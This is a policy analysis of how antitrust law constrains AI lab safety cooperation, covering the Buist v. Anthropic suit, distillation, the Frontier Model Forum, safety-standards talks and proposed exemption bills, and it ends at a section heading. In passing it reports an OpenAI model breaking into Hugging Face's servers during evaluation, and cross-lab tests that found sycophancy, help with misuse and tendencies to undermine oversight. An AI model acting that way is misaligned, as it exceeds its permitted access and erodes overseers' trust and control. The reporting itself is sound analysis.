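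In July 2024, Republican staff of the House Judiciary Committee published internal emails that made it harder to believe that GARM's members each made their own decisions. After Elon Musk bought Twitter (now X), one member had asked GARM for its views on "a possible boycott from many companies". On August 6, 2024, X sued the World Federation of Advertisers, which ran GARM, and several advertisers, alleging that they had conspired to withhold advertising. Two days later, the federation announced that it was closing GARM, saying the lawsuit had drained its resources.

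In March 2026, Jane Boyle, a federal judge in Texas, dismissed X's lawsuit. She ruled that X had not shown the kind of injury that antitrust law addresses, and barred it from filing the same claims again. By then GARM had been closed for 19 months. A lawsuit may therefore force a small consortium to close even if its members can win the case.

The dismissal is of limited help to AI labs. X was a seller whose customers had stopped buying from it, whereas AI subscribers who say that an agreement left them with a worse product allege a more familiar antitrust injury. Federal enforcers also continued to treat joint decisions about advertising as a problem. When the advertising group Omnicom bought its rival Interpublic in 2025, the FTC made it accept limits on agreements to steer advertising away from publishers because of their political views.

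The Net-Zero Insurance Alliance began with firmer rules. Eight large insurers launched it in 2021 with United Nations support, and it later required members to set targets for cutting the greenhouse gas emissions connected with the businesses they insured. Munich Re left in March 2023, citing antitrust risk. In May, 23 Republican state attorneys general wrote to the members questioning whether the targets were legal, and AXA, Allianz and others left within weeks.

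That July, the alliance dropped the requirement to set or publish targets. This removed the clearest evidence of a continuing obligation but could not undo the promises members had already made. It also gave insurers who had quit little reason to return, since they could now set the same targets alone without the legal risk. The alliance dissolved in April 2024, before any court had ruled on its requirements, and the UN replaced it with a forum that does not require members to set targets.

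Both alliances faced hostile politicians as well as antitrust claims, so better wording might not have saved them. But the insurers' experience suggests that a consortium should start with recommendations, because it is probably too late to change the rules once members have begun to leave.

### *Buist v. Anthropic*

In *Buist v. Anthropic*, filed on September 18, 2026, the subscribers suing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google also distinguish between separate and joint decisions. Huamani reports that they accuse the companies of agreeing to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability" but do not object to a company slowing its own progress for safety. They are asking for treble damages and an order to stop the alleged conduct.

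According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The subscribers who filed it treat Dario Amodei's essay as the proposal and the other executives' replies as acceptance. They rely entirely on public statements by named executives and on press reports, with no leaked emails, minutes or confidential witnesses.

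*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) separates what Anthropic would do alone from what would need cooperation. Amodei commits Anthropic "unilaterally" to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. He also proposes that AI companies in democratic countries coordinate on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. He writes that some forms of this coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support".

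That distinction helps Anthropic, but another passage may help the subscribers. Amodei argued that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A lab gets this benefit only if its rivals slow down too, as in the example of the 90-day wait. The subscribers also cite a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several labs described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. If slowing alone would hurt a company, a simultaneous slowdown looks less like a series of separate decisions. But the employees were asking the government to act, and their statement was not a promise by their employers.

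#### The request for a waiver

The subscribers argue that Amodei's request for a "narrow waiver" shows that the companies knew about the antitrust risk. They point out that no waiver exists and that no agency ordered the companies to coordinate. They also cite Altman's statement, two days after the essay, that OpenAI would not wait for a waiver. A day later, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

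Knowing that an agreement would be risky does not prove that anyone made one. A civil plaintiff does not have to show that defendants knew they were breaking the law, so the request adds less to the case than it might seem. It is mainly useful as evidence of the kind of coordination Amodei had in mind. Companies often ask whether a plan is lawful before carrying it out, and they would ask less often if courts treated asking as an admission of guilt.

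The Noerr-Pennington doctrine protects the request itself, but the Supreme Court said in *Pennington* that a judge may admit evidence of protected lobbying if it helps show the purpose of other conduct and is not unfairly prejudicial. AI companies have approached Congress and federal regulators about an exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

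The companies' motives are unlikely to decide the case. Under the engineers' case, sincere concern about safety would not excuse an agreement to compete less, and separate decisions would not become an agreement just because the companies made them for selfish reasons. Stan notes that the subscribers do not accuse the companies of inventing their safety concerns, but *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse.

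#### The likely defence

None of the four companies had responded to Huamani's request for comment the day after the lawsuit, and no court appears to have ruled on the merits as of early December 2026. The companies will probably ask the judge to dismiss the case under *Twombly*. They could argue that the public endorsements committed nobody to a particular delay, and that Lehane was describing work on a standards body, which can write tests without slowing any company down.

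The subscribers would answer that an agreement does not need precise terms and that Lehane confirmed private talks as well as public posts. His statement is probably their most useful evidence on this point, because it suggests that some of the companies did more than read one another's essays. It is weaker evidence against SpaceXAI, which he did not mention.

If the judge lets the case proceed, the subscribers could demand internal messages about those talks and ask for records from the Frontier Model Forum, to which three of the four defendants belong. They would then have thousands of documents to draw on besides any carefully worded recommendation.

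### Choosing words for a recommendation

A consortium can make its documents easier to defend by describing risks and methods and leaving out what members intend to do:

| Risky wording | Safer wording | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Members have agreed to test agents for hidden instructions." | "This test can show whether an agent obeys hidden instructions." | It explains the method without recording a promise |
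| "No member will release a model that scores above 50." | "A score above 50 suggests that a model needs further safeguards." | It leaves the release decision to each company |
| "The industry must slow down together." | "Developers should allow enough time to complete their safety tests." | It gives each company a reason to act alone |
| "Members will report their progress by March." | "Developers may find it useful to publish their test results." | It does not create a system for checking compliance |

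Changing "will" to "should" would only make the document misleading if members have privately promised not to release high-scoring models. Executives also need to follow the same rule in public, since the subscribers built their case on essays and social media posts that no consortium had edited. An executive can safely say "we will finish our tests before release", but adding "and we expect our competitors to do the same" would let plaintiffs argue that the first statement was an offer.

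In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed legislation to govern the pace of development and described the steps Anthropic had already taken as "voluntary and unilateral". He also explained how a practice can spread without an agreement. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few such conversations.

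This is competition on safety, which antitrust law permits. It works best for practices that recruits or customers notice and value, such as publishing risk reports or admitting outside evaluators. A lab that delays its best model by three months may also win some recruits, but it could lose customers to a rival that did not wait.

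## Subjects kept off the agenda, and the safety work left undone

Some safety work helps only if rivals do it together, so a recommendation that each company is free to ignore cannot replace it. Much of that work also involves commercial subjects. For example, labs cannot coordinate a delay without discussing release dates, and one lab can hardly warn another about an abusive user without identifying a customer.

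No AI safety consortium appears to have published a complete list of forbidden subjects. The Linux Foundation's policy lists product introduction dates, and the OASIS summary lists prices and the division of customers. A careful lawyer would add training plans and computing budgets, because these reveal a lab's costs and next product. Joint refusals to deal, in which rivals agree not to do business with someone, are risky under any policy.

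| Subject kept off the agenda | Safety work that becomes difficult |
|---|---|
| Prices | Making free or cheap accounts less attractive to abusers at every lab |
| Release dates | Coordinated delays, and longer government access to models before release |
| Training plans | Warnings before a risky training run, and tests of rivals' unreleased models |
| Computing budgets | A shared limit on the computing power used for training |
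| Customers | Warnings about people whom one lab has banned for abuse |
| Joint refusals to deal | Blocking an abusive user at every lab |

Leaving prices off the agenda does very little harm to safety, since each lab can tighten the terms of its own free accounts. Leaving out computing budgets does more harm, because labs that wanted to limit the size of training runs would need those figures to check compliance. But if a lab says it has reserved 100,000 chips from January to April, its rivals can also estimate how large its next model will be and when training will end.

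### Longer government access before release

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary government review of new frontier models before their release. According to Just Security, the order provides for 30 days, although earlier reports had mentioned 90. Several labs might be willing to give the government more than 30 days but fear losing customers to a rival that gives less. If they agreed on 90 days, they would also be agreeing on a minimum delay before each release.

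Antitrust law lets any lab offer the government 90 days on its own, but makes it risky for a lab to seek a promise that its rivals will do the same. The government could reduce this risk by asking each lab separately and keeping the answers confidential, but each lab would then have to decide without knowing how the others had responded.

Just Security also suggests that the government could test models earlier in their development. One reason is that an OpenAI model broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was evaluating the model. A lab can arrange earlier tests with an agency without telling its rivals anything. It would need their cooperation only if the tests slowed it down so much that it was unwilling to accept them unless its rivals did too.

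### Tests of a rival's unreleased model

Researchers at one lab may know an attack that another lab's testers have never tried. But testing the other lab's next model would show these researchers what it could do and roughly when it would be ready, and their employer could use both facts to plan its own launch.

An independent tester can do much of this work instead. Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, describes an auditor working inside a company's facilities under a non-disclosure agreement in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). Rival labs could send the auditor their hardest tests without seeing the results. The auditor might still miss something that the person who invented an attack would notice, and the rivals would not learn whether their own models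 had the same weakness.

Toner also argues that companies could disclose most of the information of greatest public interest without damaging their competitiveness, if they chose the right audience. Her examples include the results of dangerous-capability tests and a developer's reasons for believing its safeguards are good enough. A lab can give these to the government or an auditor without sending them to a competitor, even if its consortium bans discussion of unreleased models.

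### Adversarial distillation

Adversarial distillation is harder for each lab to deal with alone, because the same people may be copying several labs' models at once. A distiller opens accounts, sends a model large numbers of prompts and trains its own model on the answers. The new model can acquire some of the original's abilities without its safeguards.

Toner cites a report in which Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with its models to three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. The exchanges went through more than 24,000 accounts, an average of about 670 per account, which an ordinary business customer could easily exceed.

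Labs could find these networks more easily if they compared evidence. Suppose a distiller sends five million prompts to each of three labs, and each lab investigates any group of accounts that sends more than six million. None of the labs would investigate on its own, but if they combined their evidence, they would see 15 million prompts from the same source.

Just Security lists some useful evidence identified by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank: account details, the networks the accounts connect from, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts. A hash is a short code calculated from a text. Two labs can compare hashes to find out whether they received the same prompt without showing each other the text. Comparing hashes would not catch a distiller that changed a word each time, because even a small change produces a different hash.

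It is unclear how much safety the labs would gain by stopping distillation. Chris Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's director, told Congress that leading foreign models had once been 12 to 18 months behind American ones and were now four to six months behind. He thought the growth of distillation was partly responsible. Toner considers it unlikely that distillation is the main reason Chinese developers keep up, since they also innovate and have other ways to acquire American technology. Distillation can help a developer skip some stages of training, but it does not produce a complete copy of the model. Shortly after Toner testified, the Forum described in written testimony a narrower risk that does not depend on who is ahead: criminals can use an openly released distilled model without having to defeat the original developer's safeguards.

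#### From warning to joint action

The antitrust risk depends on how far the labs go:

| What the labs do together | What it involves | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Describe how distillers behave | Technical patterns | Low |
| Compare possible defences | Technical methods, with no promise to use them | Low |
| Name accounts suspected of distillation | Information about customers | Moderate |
| Agree to block those accounts | A joint refusal to deal | High |
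| Agree to offer new models only to trusted customers | A limit on output | Very high |

The Supreme Court considered a similar exchange of customer information in *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925). Cement makers let building contractors reserve enough cement for a particular job at a fixed price. When prices rose, some contractors claimed more than the job needed, often by reserving cement for the same job with several makers. The makers' association circulated details of these contracts so that its members could spot the abuse. The Court found no violation, because the makers were protecting themselves against fraud and had not agreed on how to treat their customers.

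A lab that warns its rivals about a network of fake accounts has a similar defence, as long as each recipient decides for itself what to do. But the contractors were only customers, whereas a distiller may be building a cheaper competitor to the labs' own models. A plaintiff could argue that the labs were using safety as a pretext to keep that competitor out. The labs should therefore share evidence of abuse and not, for example, a list of everyone who uses their models to develop AI.

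Jointly limiting the release of models would be the hardest step to defend. Anthropic first offered its Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding software flaws, only to a trusted group, which made it harder to misuse or distil. Just Security points out that one lab's restraint achieves little if distillers can copy a comparable model from another lab. Coordination would close that gap, but rivals would be agreeing to refuse most of their customers.

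#### What the Forum has and has not done

Public accounts of the labs' cooperation on distillation seem to conflict. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 6, 2026) cited people familiar with the matter in reporting that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation. Just Security later wrote that US companies "are not collaborating with each other to stop this adversarial extraction".

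Meserole was more precise on June 4, when Representative Vince Fong asked him about Chinese AI at a House hearing. The transcript is in Hendrix (2026), *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*. Speaking only for the Forum, Meserole said that antitrust law had made the Forum cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and that members "have not had a conversation about how to counter it" because of antitrust concerns.

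These accounts are consistent if detecting distillation and stopping it are separate activities. The Forum's members share some information that helps them recognise distillation, but they have not discussed what to do about it. Just Security's statement is accurate if it refers to joint action to stop distillation, and the same article acknowledges some sharing through the Forum.

Meserole did not say whether members name suspicious accounts or only describe general patterns, and Bloomberg Law's report does not make this clear either. A lab may also have blocked distillers after receiving a warning, which would counter distillation without a joint decision.

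Taken literally, Meserole's statement describes a restriction much stricter than the law requires. Members could discuss how to make a model's answers less useful for training, or which identity checks are hard to fool, without agreeing to adopt either, and this would be no riskier than discussing how to fix a jailbreak. The antitrust risk would be more serious if they promised to use the same checks or turn away the same customers.

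### The 2025 OpenAI–Anthropic evaluation

Two of the Forum's members, OpenAI and Anthropic, have tested each other's models without using a consortium. In the early summer of 2025, each ran its own safety tests on models the other had already released. They published their findings on August 27.

Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each lab used the other's models through the same kind of programming interface that customers use. Each also switched off some safeguards outside its models, such as filters, that would have interfered with the other's tests, which let the testers see how the models themselves behaved.

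Anthropic looked for harmful tendencies, such as flattering users, helping with misuse and undermining human oversight. It found that, overall, o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as or better than its own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users with dangerous requests, including some about drugs and biological weapons. Every model except o3 showed some tendency to tell users what they wanted to hear.

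OpenAI focused on jailbreaks, invented facts, deceptive behaviour and conflicts between a developer's instructions and a user's. The Claude models followed the developer's instructions well but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to provoke invented facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often but made more mistakes.

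The exercise shows that rivals can learn something useful from each other with fairly little antitrust risk. The models were already on sale, so the results revealed no launch plans. Each lab chose its own tests, and customers could read the findings. Neither lab promised to change or withdraw a model that did badly.

Those precautions also made the results less useful. OpenAI had released GPT-5 earlier in August, so the published findings did not cover its newest model. Customers had been using the tested models for weeks or months, and abusers could have exploited any serious weakness for just as long. The labs could have avoided that delay only by testing unreleased models, which would have created other problems.

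Commercial rivalry continued alongside the safety work. At the start of August, WIRED reported that Anthropic had accused OpenAI's engineers of breaking its terms of service and had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests. A safety exchange between competitors can therefore survive a commercial dispute, but only if each company is willing to keep that access open.

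### The talks disclosed in September 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also discussed common safety standards outside the Forum. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the talks began before Dario Amodei published his September 2026 essay on slowing AI development.

Chris Lehane, the OpenAI policy chief who confirmed the talks on September 15, said that the three companies did not need an antitrust waiver to coordinate on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). He cited airlines as an industry whose members help one another with safety. US airlines pool safety data, but they do much of this through a programme with the Federal Aviation Administration and do not use the data to agree on how many flights to offer. The example supports sharing accident reports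 much better than it supports a joint slowdown.

The companies have since tentatively named their planned body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Li Jia (李佳) reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language summary of The Information's later reporting, that the body would specify how labs should carry out their existing safety promises, in addition to its work on testing, incident reports and auditors.

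Rules for incident reports and auditors carry relatively little antitrust risk if the labs write them fairly. Specifying how labs should carry out their earlier promises would be riskier if the body replaced the labs' separate risk thresholds under the 2024 Seoul commitments with a common one.

The working group had not decided whether the body should test models itself or how it would divide that work with the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It did not expect the first round of evaluations to cover Meta or many open-source developers, though they could be included later if their models became capable enough. Li reports that some in the industry fear the body could become a barrier to competitors, particularly open-source developers.

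The White House reportedly told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved. That encouragement would not protect them from an antitrust suit, since the Supreme Court rejected a similar defense from oil companies in *Socony-Vacuum*. But it does make it less likely that the lack of cooperation is due to the current administration opposing all joint safety work.

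### Which kinds of cooperation carry little risk

The most systematic survey of these questions, *AI & Antitrust: Reconciling Tensions between Competition Law and Cooperative AI Development* (2021), predates the current dispute by several years. In it, Shin-Shin Hua, an antitrust lawyer, and Haydn Belfield, who studied catastrophic risks at the University of Cambridge, examined 14 proposed forms of cooperation under European Union law. They concluded that these should not raise serious competition concerns if companies structure them carefully.

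Their list ranges from information exchange and technical standards to promises that would transform a company's business. For example, in the Assist Clause of its charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another safety-conscious project and start helping it if that project came close to building artificial general intelligence first. Under the Windfall Clause, a company would promise in advance to share extraordinarily large profits from AI with the public.

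Applying the US rules to some of these ideas gives a rough ranking:

| Form of cooperation | Antitrust risk in the US | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing reports of past incidents | Low | The reports need not reveal future plans |
| Writing safety benchmarks and standards | Low, if the procedure is fair | Companies can decide separately whether to use them |
| Monitoring one another's safety practices | Low to high | Published policies are safe to compare, but training schedules are not |
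| A joint promise to share extraordinary profits | Uncertain | It may weaken each company's incentive to compete |
| A joint promise to stop competing and assist the leader | Very high | It removes a competitor from the market |

OpenAI made its Assist Clause promise alone, so Section 1 did not apply to it. Section 1 would apply if OpenAI and the leading project agreed on when OpenAI would stop competing.

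The European conclusion does not fully apply in the United States. Article 101(1) of the EU's main competition treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition, much as Section 1 does, but Article 101(3) exempts some agreements whose benefits outweigh the harm. US courts are less willing to consider benefits that do not come from competition. Hua and Belfield expect cooperation that causes concern in Europe to cause similar concern elsewhere. But a US court could find an agreement unlawful even if it qualifies for the European exemption.

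The low-risk activities are the ones consortia already carry out. MLCommons writes benchmarks, CoSAI publishes security guides and the Forum's members exchange warnings. US law has not prevented this work, but Hua and Belfield recognised that legal uncertainty could discourage companies even if no enforcer acted.

### Law, caution or commercial interest

Antitrust law best explains the lack of coordinated delays and joint bans. A court could treat either as an agreement to limit output or refuse customers, and a sincere concern about safety would be a weak defence. The subscribers' lawsuit over the alleged slowdown shows that private plaintiffs will sue even when the companies have announced no specific delay.

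Lawyers' caution better explains why Forum members have not discussed technical defences against distillation. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often say off the record that their companies' lawyers are a central reason for not cooperating more. It also quotes a 2024 analysis in which the Institute for Law & AI predicted that "risk-averse in-house legal teams" would block most cooperation between ordinary employees unless the government offered guidance or a safe harbour.

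Such caution can be rational for a company even if it is bad for everyone else. If a conversation carried a 1% risk of a $1.5 billion award, the expected cost would be $15 million before legal fees. The company would bear all that cost, while much of the benefit of preventing a disaster would go to the public. A lawyer is also less likely to get into trouble for forbidding a harmless conversation than for approving one that ends in court.

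The Forum does not appear to have obtained a business review, in which the Justice Department says whether it intends to challenge a proposed plan. Asking for one could have reduced the uncertainty. The electric power institute did so before its members began sharing security information in 2000. Just Security objects that such reviews often take months, which is too slow for an urgent warning, but the Forum could have asked about a general plan for dealing with distillation and used the answer for years.

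Commercial interest may explain other gaps. Toner notes that AI companies must balance preventing misuse against giving customers easy access. Suppose a lab has 10 million accounts, of which 24,000 belong to distillers. A detector that catches 90% of the distillers and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else would flag about 21,600 distillers and 49,900 legitimate customers. If evidence from rivals cut the rate of wrong flags to 0.1%, the detector would flag about 10,000 legitimate customers, and the lab would still have to decide whether stopping the distillers was worth annoying those customers.

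Distillation is nevertheless a poor example of companies neglecting safety for profit, because the labs would profit from stopping it. They spend large sums on models that distillers use to build cheaper alternatives. If the labs avoid joint action despite that incentive, legal worries become a more convincing explanation. The incentive is weaker for Amazon and Microsoft, which also sell access to other companies' models and began offering DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025.

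When a lab neglects safety work it could do alone, commercial interest is a more likely reason than antitrust law. A lab that says antitrust law prevents longer government testing can still give the government 90 days to test its own model. If it refuses because a rival might launch first, the immediate obstacle is competition, and antitrust law matters only because it prevents the labs from agreeing to delay their launches.

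#### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The explanations overlap, since unclear law makes lawyers cautious and a company can use legal risk as an excuse for avoiding expensive work. Several kinds of evidence could still help:

- **Rejected proposals.** A consortium could publish how many safety proposals its members made, how many the lawyers rejected and how long each decision took. It could do this without revealing confidential legal advice. If nobody had proposed a discussion of defences against distillation, lawyers could not have been the only obstacle.
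- **Government answers.** If the Justice Department refused to approve a narrow plan for sharing evidence, the law would be a real barrier. If it approved the plan and members still shared nothing, commercial interest would be a better explanation.
- **Differences between companies.** Labs that face the same law but reach different decisions probably differ in caution or commercial interest. Lehane saw no need for a waiver three days after Amodei asked for one, although Amodei was discussing limits on the pace of development as well as common standards.
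- **Work with no commercial benefit.** If labs readily shared evidence about distillers but not equally safe information about protecting the public, profit would probably be influencing their choices.

Michael Daniel of the Cyber Threat Alliance saw little change in cybersecurity information exchanges when their antitrust exemption lapsed, so established groups may have enough trust and experience to tolerate some legal risk. The same may not be true of a new exchange among AI labs, which compete more closely and may be discussing one another's next products.

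Most of the people describing the problem have an interest in the answer. Meserole works for an organisation that the labs fund, and he has asked for clearer antitrust guidance. Just Security's writers helped develop legislation that would protect cooperation. Amodei and Lehane speak for companies that the subscribers are suing, and Lehane has a particular reason to say the talks were lawful without a waiver. Employees who blame their lawyers may be right, but they usually cannot reveal the legal advice they received.

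Meserole's account of what Forum members have not discussed is more reliable than his explanation of why. He runs the organisation, was testifying under oath, and should know directly what its members have discussed. He believes antitrust concerns were the reason and may be right, but Congress did not ask him whether any member had proposed the discussion, which lawyers had objected, or what they had said was illegal.

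## Proposals to let safety consortia discuss more

Congress, the antitrust agencies and the White House could each remove some of the legal risk that keeps these subjects off consortium agendas. The main proposals differ in what they would open to discussion and what they would require in return:

| Proposal | What a consortium would have to build | Subjects it could open | Main risk of abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
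| A new antitrust exemption | Controls on received information, records of its purpose and notices of joint delays | Release dates, training plans, computing budgets and abusive customers | Labs present a commercial delay as a safety measure |
| Agency guidance | A written plan that fits the guidance | Abusive customers and shared defences | Members stretch vague wording |
| Market-share safe harbours | Evidence of members' shares of every affected market | Joint research plans | Members define the market too broadly |
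| NCRPA coverage for pauses | Fixed triggers, a time limit and a review process | Release dates and training plans | Members choose triggers that mostly stop their rivals |
| A formal agreement led by the government | Meetings that follow official rules | Any subject that officials approve | Officials favour the companies they invite |

### A bill to exempt work on AI security

On July 23, 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the broadest of these proposals. Under the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), companies could work together to reduce the risk that:

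- China, Russia, North Korea or Iran steals, distils or weaponises AI in a way that seriously threatens national security;
- AI substantially helps someone to develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon;
- AI disrupts critical infrastructure, with serious effects on security or public health;
- AI becomes much harder for the people responsible for it to oversee, control or shut down;
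- AI improves itself or other AI in a way that makes one of these outcomes substantially more likely;
- someone gains unauthorised access to AI, either for one of those four countries or in a way that creates a substantial risk of the other outcomes.

Bias and most consumer fraud are not on the list, so the bill would help the Frontier Model Forum much more than Partnership on AI.

The bill would protect two kinds of cooperation. First, companies could exchange information or assistance, such as data, software and staff. For example, a lab could tell its rivals how an unreleased model scored on a virology test, an exchange the 2015 cybersecurity Act almost certainly does not cover. Second, companies could agree to delay or limit the training, testing, release or use of AI. To do so, they would have to discuss release dates, and often training plans and computing budgets.

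#### What companies would have to prove

A company that relied on the exemption would have to show that it more likely than not acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing a covered risk. Under the bill's definition of that phrase, only an insubstantial part of the action could serve other purposes.

Suppose three labs discover that their next models can help design viruses, and they postpone all three for 60 days while they build a filter. If they could have released the models on time with the biology features switched off, a plaintiff could argue that much of the delay served a purpose other than safety. An email in which a manager welcomed the chance to catch up with a rival would strengthen that argument.

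A company that received information would also have to use it for security and have reasonable internal controls to limit other uses. The Forum already lists permitted uses, so its members would mainly need records of who read each report and what they did with it.

These conditions would help a court catch companies that used safety as a pretext, but they would also make it harder to end a lawsuit early. The judge would have to decide whether to believe a defendant's account of its own motives, and the plaintiff would usually get to read the defendant's emails before that decision. A small consortium could still run out of money before it won, as the advertisers' federation said GARM did.

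#### Notice without approval

Before starting a joint delay, companies would have to send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction, but they would not need the department's approval. The bill sets no waiting period, so companies could stop releasing models the same day they send the notice. It also sets no maximum length for a delay.

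That speed would be valuable in an emergency, but the government could stop a harmful agreement only by going to court, probably after the agreement had taken effect. It could obtain an order if the companies failed to prove their purpose, or if their conduct was likely to increase the covered risks overall. The second ground might apply if an American delay seemed likely to help a Chinese lab take the lead.

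The department would also have to withhold the notices from the public and could use them only to seek a court order. By contrast, anyone can read a short version of an NCRPA notice in the Federal Register. Under the bill, subscribers might see several labs postpone their launches without learning that the labs had agreed to do so. Secrecy makes sense until the labs fix a dangerous flaw, but Congress could require the department to publish the notice afterward.

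#### Gaps in the bill's limits

The information-sharing exemption expressly excludes price fixing, dividing up markets, monopolisation, boycotts and exchanges of price or cost information. Those exclusions do not apply to agreements to delay or limit AI. The Office of Sen. Banks (2026) says the bill preserves existing protections against price fixing, but whether it does so for these agreements would depend on how strictly courts read "exclusive purpose".

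For example, labs might agree to end free accounts because abusers prefer them. This would limit the use of AI but also raise the price from zero for millions of other people. A court would probably find that increasing revenue was a substantial part of the agreement's purpose. An express ban on price fixing would make the outcome less open to dispute.

Similarly, if labs shared a list of accounts suspected of distilling their models and agreed to block them, the agreement might count as a boycott, which the information-sharing exemption excludes. The labs might then notify the Justice Department and describe the agreement as a limit on the use of AI.

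The list of risks is also broad, because it covers AI's "potential" to cause the listed harms. Nearly every frontier model has some potential to help with a cyberattack, so labs could name a covered risk for almost any release. Preventing abuse would therefore depend mostly on the requirement to prove an exclusive purpose.

#### Who wrote the bill and where it stands

The Just Security article argues that the safeguards make abuse highly unlikely, but its writers helped develop the proposal. They drafted a version in 2025 through the Law Reform Institute, which later advised the bill's sponsors and supports it. The main exemption in a May 2025 draft, as quoted by Felstead, covered information and assistance but did not mention agreements to delay AI. The 2026 bill is broader in that respect but stricter about the companies' purpose.

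The advocacy group Encode AI also supports it. In a statement released by the Office of Sen. Schiff (2026), its co-executive director Sunny Gandhi argued that companies able to coordinate without legal risk would "lose the excuse for staying silent".

The Senate bill went to the Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)* (2026). Representatives Bob Latta, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, introduced a House version. That bill went to the House Judiciary Committee, according to FastDemocracy's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). Neither bill appears to have advanced by early December 2026.

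Supporters have also tried to add an exemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the bill earlier in the year. It is unclear whether the final version will contain one.

### What agency guidance could settle

The Justice Department and the FTC could issue guidance without waiting for Congress. RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks and several other organisations asked for guidance on AI security during the agencies' 2026 inquiry, according to Just Security. The Trump administration had promised in April to help companies coordinate against distillation.

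Useful guidance would answer practical questions, such as whether labs may compare the network addresses of suspicious accounts and whether they must first remove customers' names. A consortium could then write its procedures to match. Specific examples would also be harder to abuse than a general phrase such as "legitimate safety work", which members might stretch to cover a discussion of launch dates.

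However, guidance would not stop subscribers or state attorneys general from suing. The agencies' 2014 statement on cybersecurity left enough uncertainty that Congress passed an exemption 20 months later. Guidance also cannot overrule the engineers' case, so a judge hearing a private lawsuit over a joint delay could still reject safety as a justification. It would therefore work best for exchanges of technical information, which courts would probably allow anyway.

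A business review of one proposed plan would be more specific. Felstead explains that the Justice Department generally gives one of three answers: it does not currently intend to sue, it declines to state its intentions, or it will sue. A refusal to state its intentions could leave labs worse off, because they would have described their plan to an enforcer without getting any reassurance. Felstead suggests this may be one reason the labs have not requested a review. The department could reduce the risk by inviting them to apply.

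### Testing the 20% and 25% thresholds

Another proposal would protect collaborations whose members have a small share of the market. The International Center for Law & Economics' *ICLE Comments on DOJ/FTC Guidance on Business Collaborations* asks the agencies to restore their old 20% safe harbour. It also proposes a 25% limit for joint research and development, taken from European Union rules.

Suppose that five invented labs sell frontier AI services. Alder has 35% of the market, Birch 25%, Cedar 15%, Dogwood 4% and Elm 3%, and other companies have the rest. They could form several groups:

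| Members | Combined share | Within the 20% general limit? | Within the 25% research limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder, Birch and Cedar | 75% | No | No |
| Cedar, Dogwood and Elm | 22% | No | Yes |
| Dogwood and Elm | 7% | Yes | Yes |

A body of market leaders would almost certainly fail both tests. Six members would meet the limits only if their market shares averaged no more than about 3.3% for general cooperation or 4.2% for research. Arguing that they compete in a much larger market, such as all business software, would not be enough, because the limits apply to every market the collaboration affects.

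The centre also proposes a two-year grace period for groups that outgrow a limit. This would help Cedar, Dogwood and Elm if their joint research succeeded and their combined share rose to 30%, but not a consortium that included the market leaders from the start.

Small labs would still face limits, because the 20% safe harbour, like the old one, would exclude per se offences and agreements that the agencies would challenge without a detailed market analysis. If Dogwood and Elm agreed to delay their releases, the safe harbour might not protect them, even with 7% of the market. The thresholds would mainly help smaller labs share the cost of safety research.

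#### Safe harbours without a market-share limit

Two of the centre's other proposals would apply to companies of any size. One would protect a data exchange if an independent third party runs it, the data are aggregated or anonymised, and members leave out current prices, output, capacity and business plans. The exchange would also have to give other companies in the market access on non-discriminatory terms.

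The Forum's current exchange would probably not qualify, because Forum members control it and other developers cannot join on request. The Forum could hire an independent administrator and open the exchange to every AI developer, but more people could then leak a working jailbreak.

The other proposal would protect companies that share technical information about cyberattacks and defences, as long as they leave out commercial details. It suits the Forum better because it does not require open access. It would cover information about the methods of hackers trying to steal a model, but probably not a warning that an unreleased model can help design a virus.

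### Felstead's conditions for a joint pause

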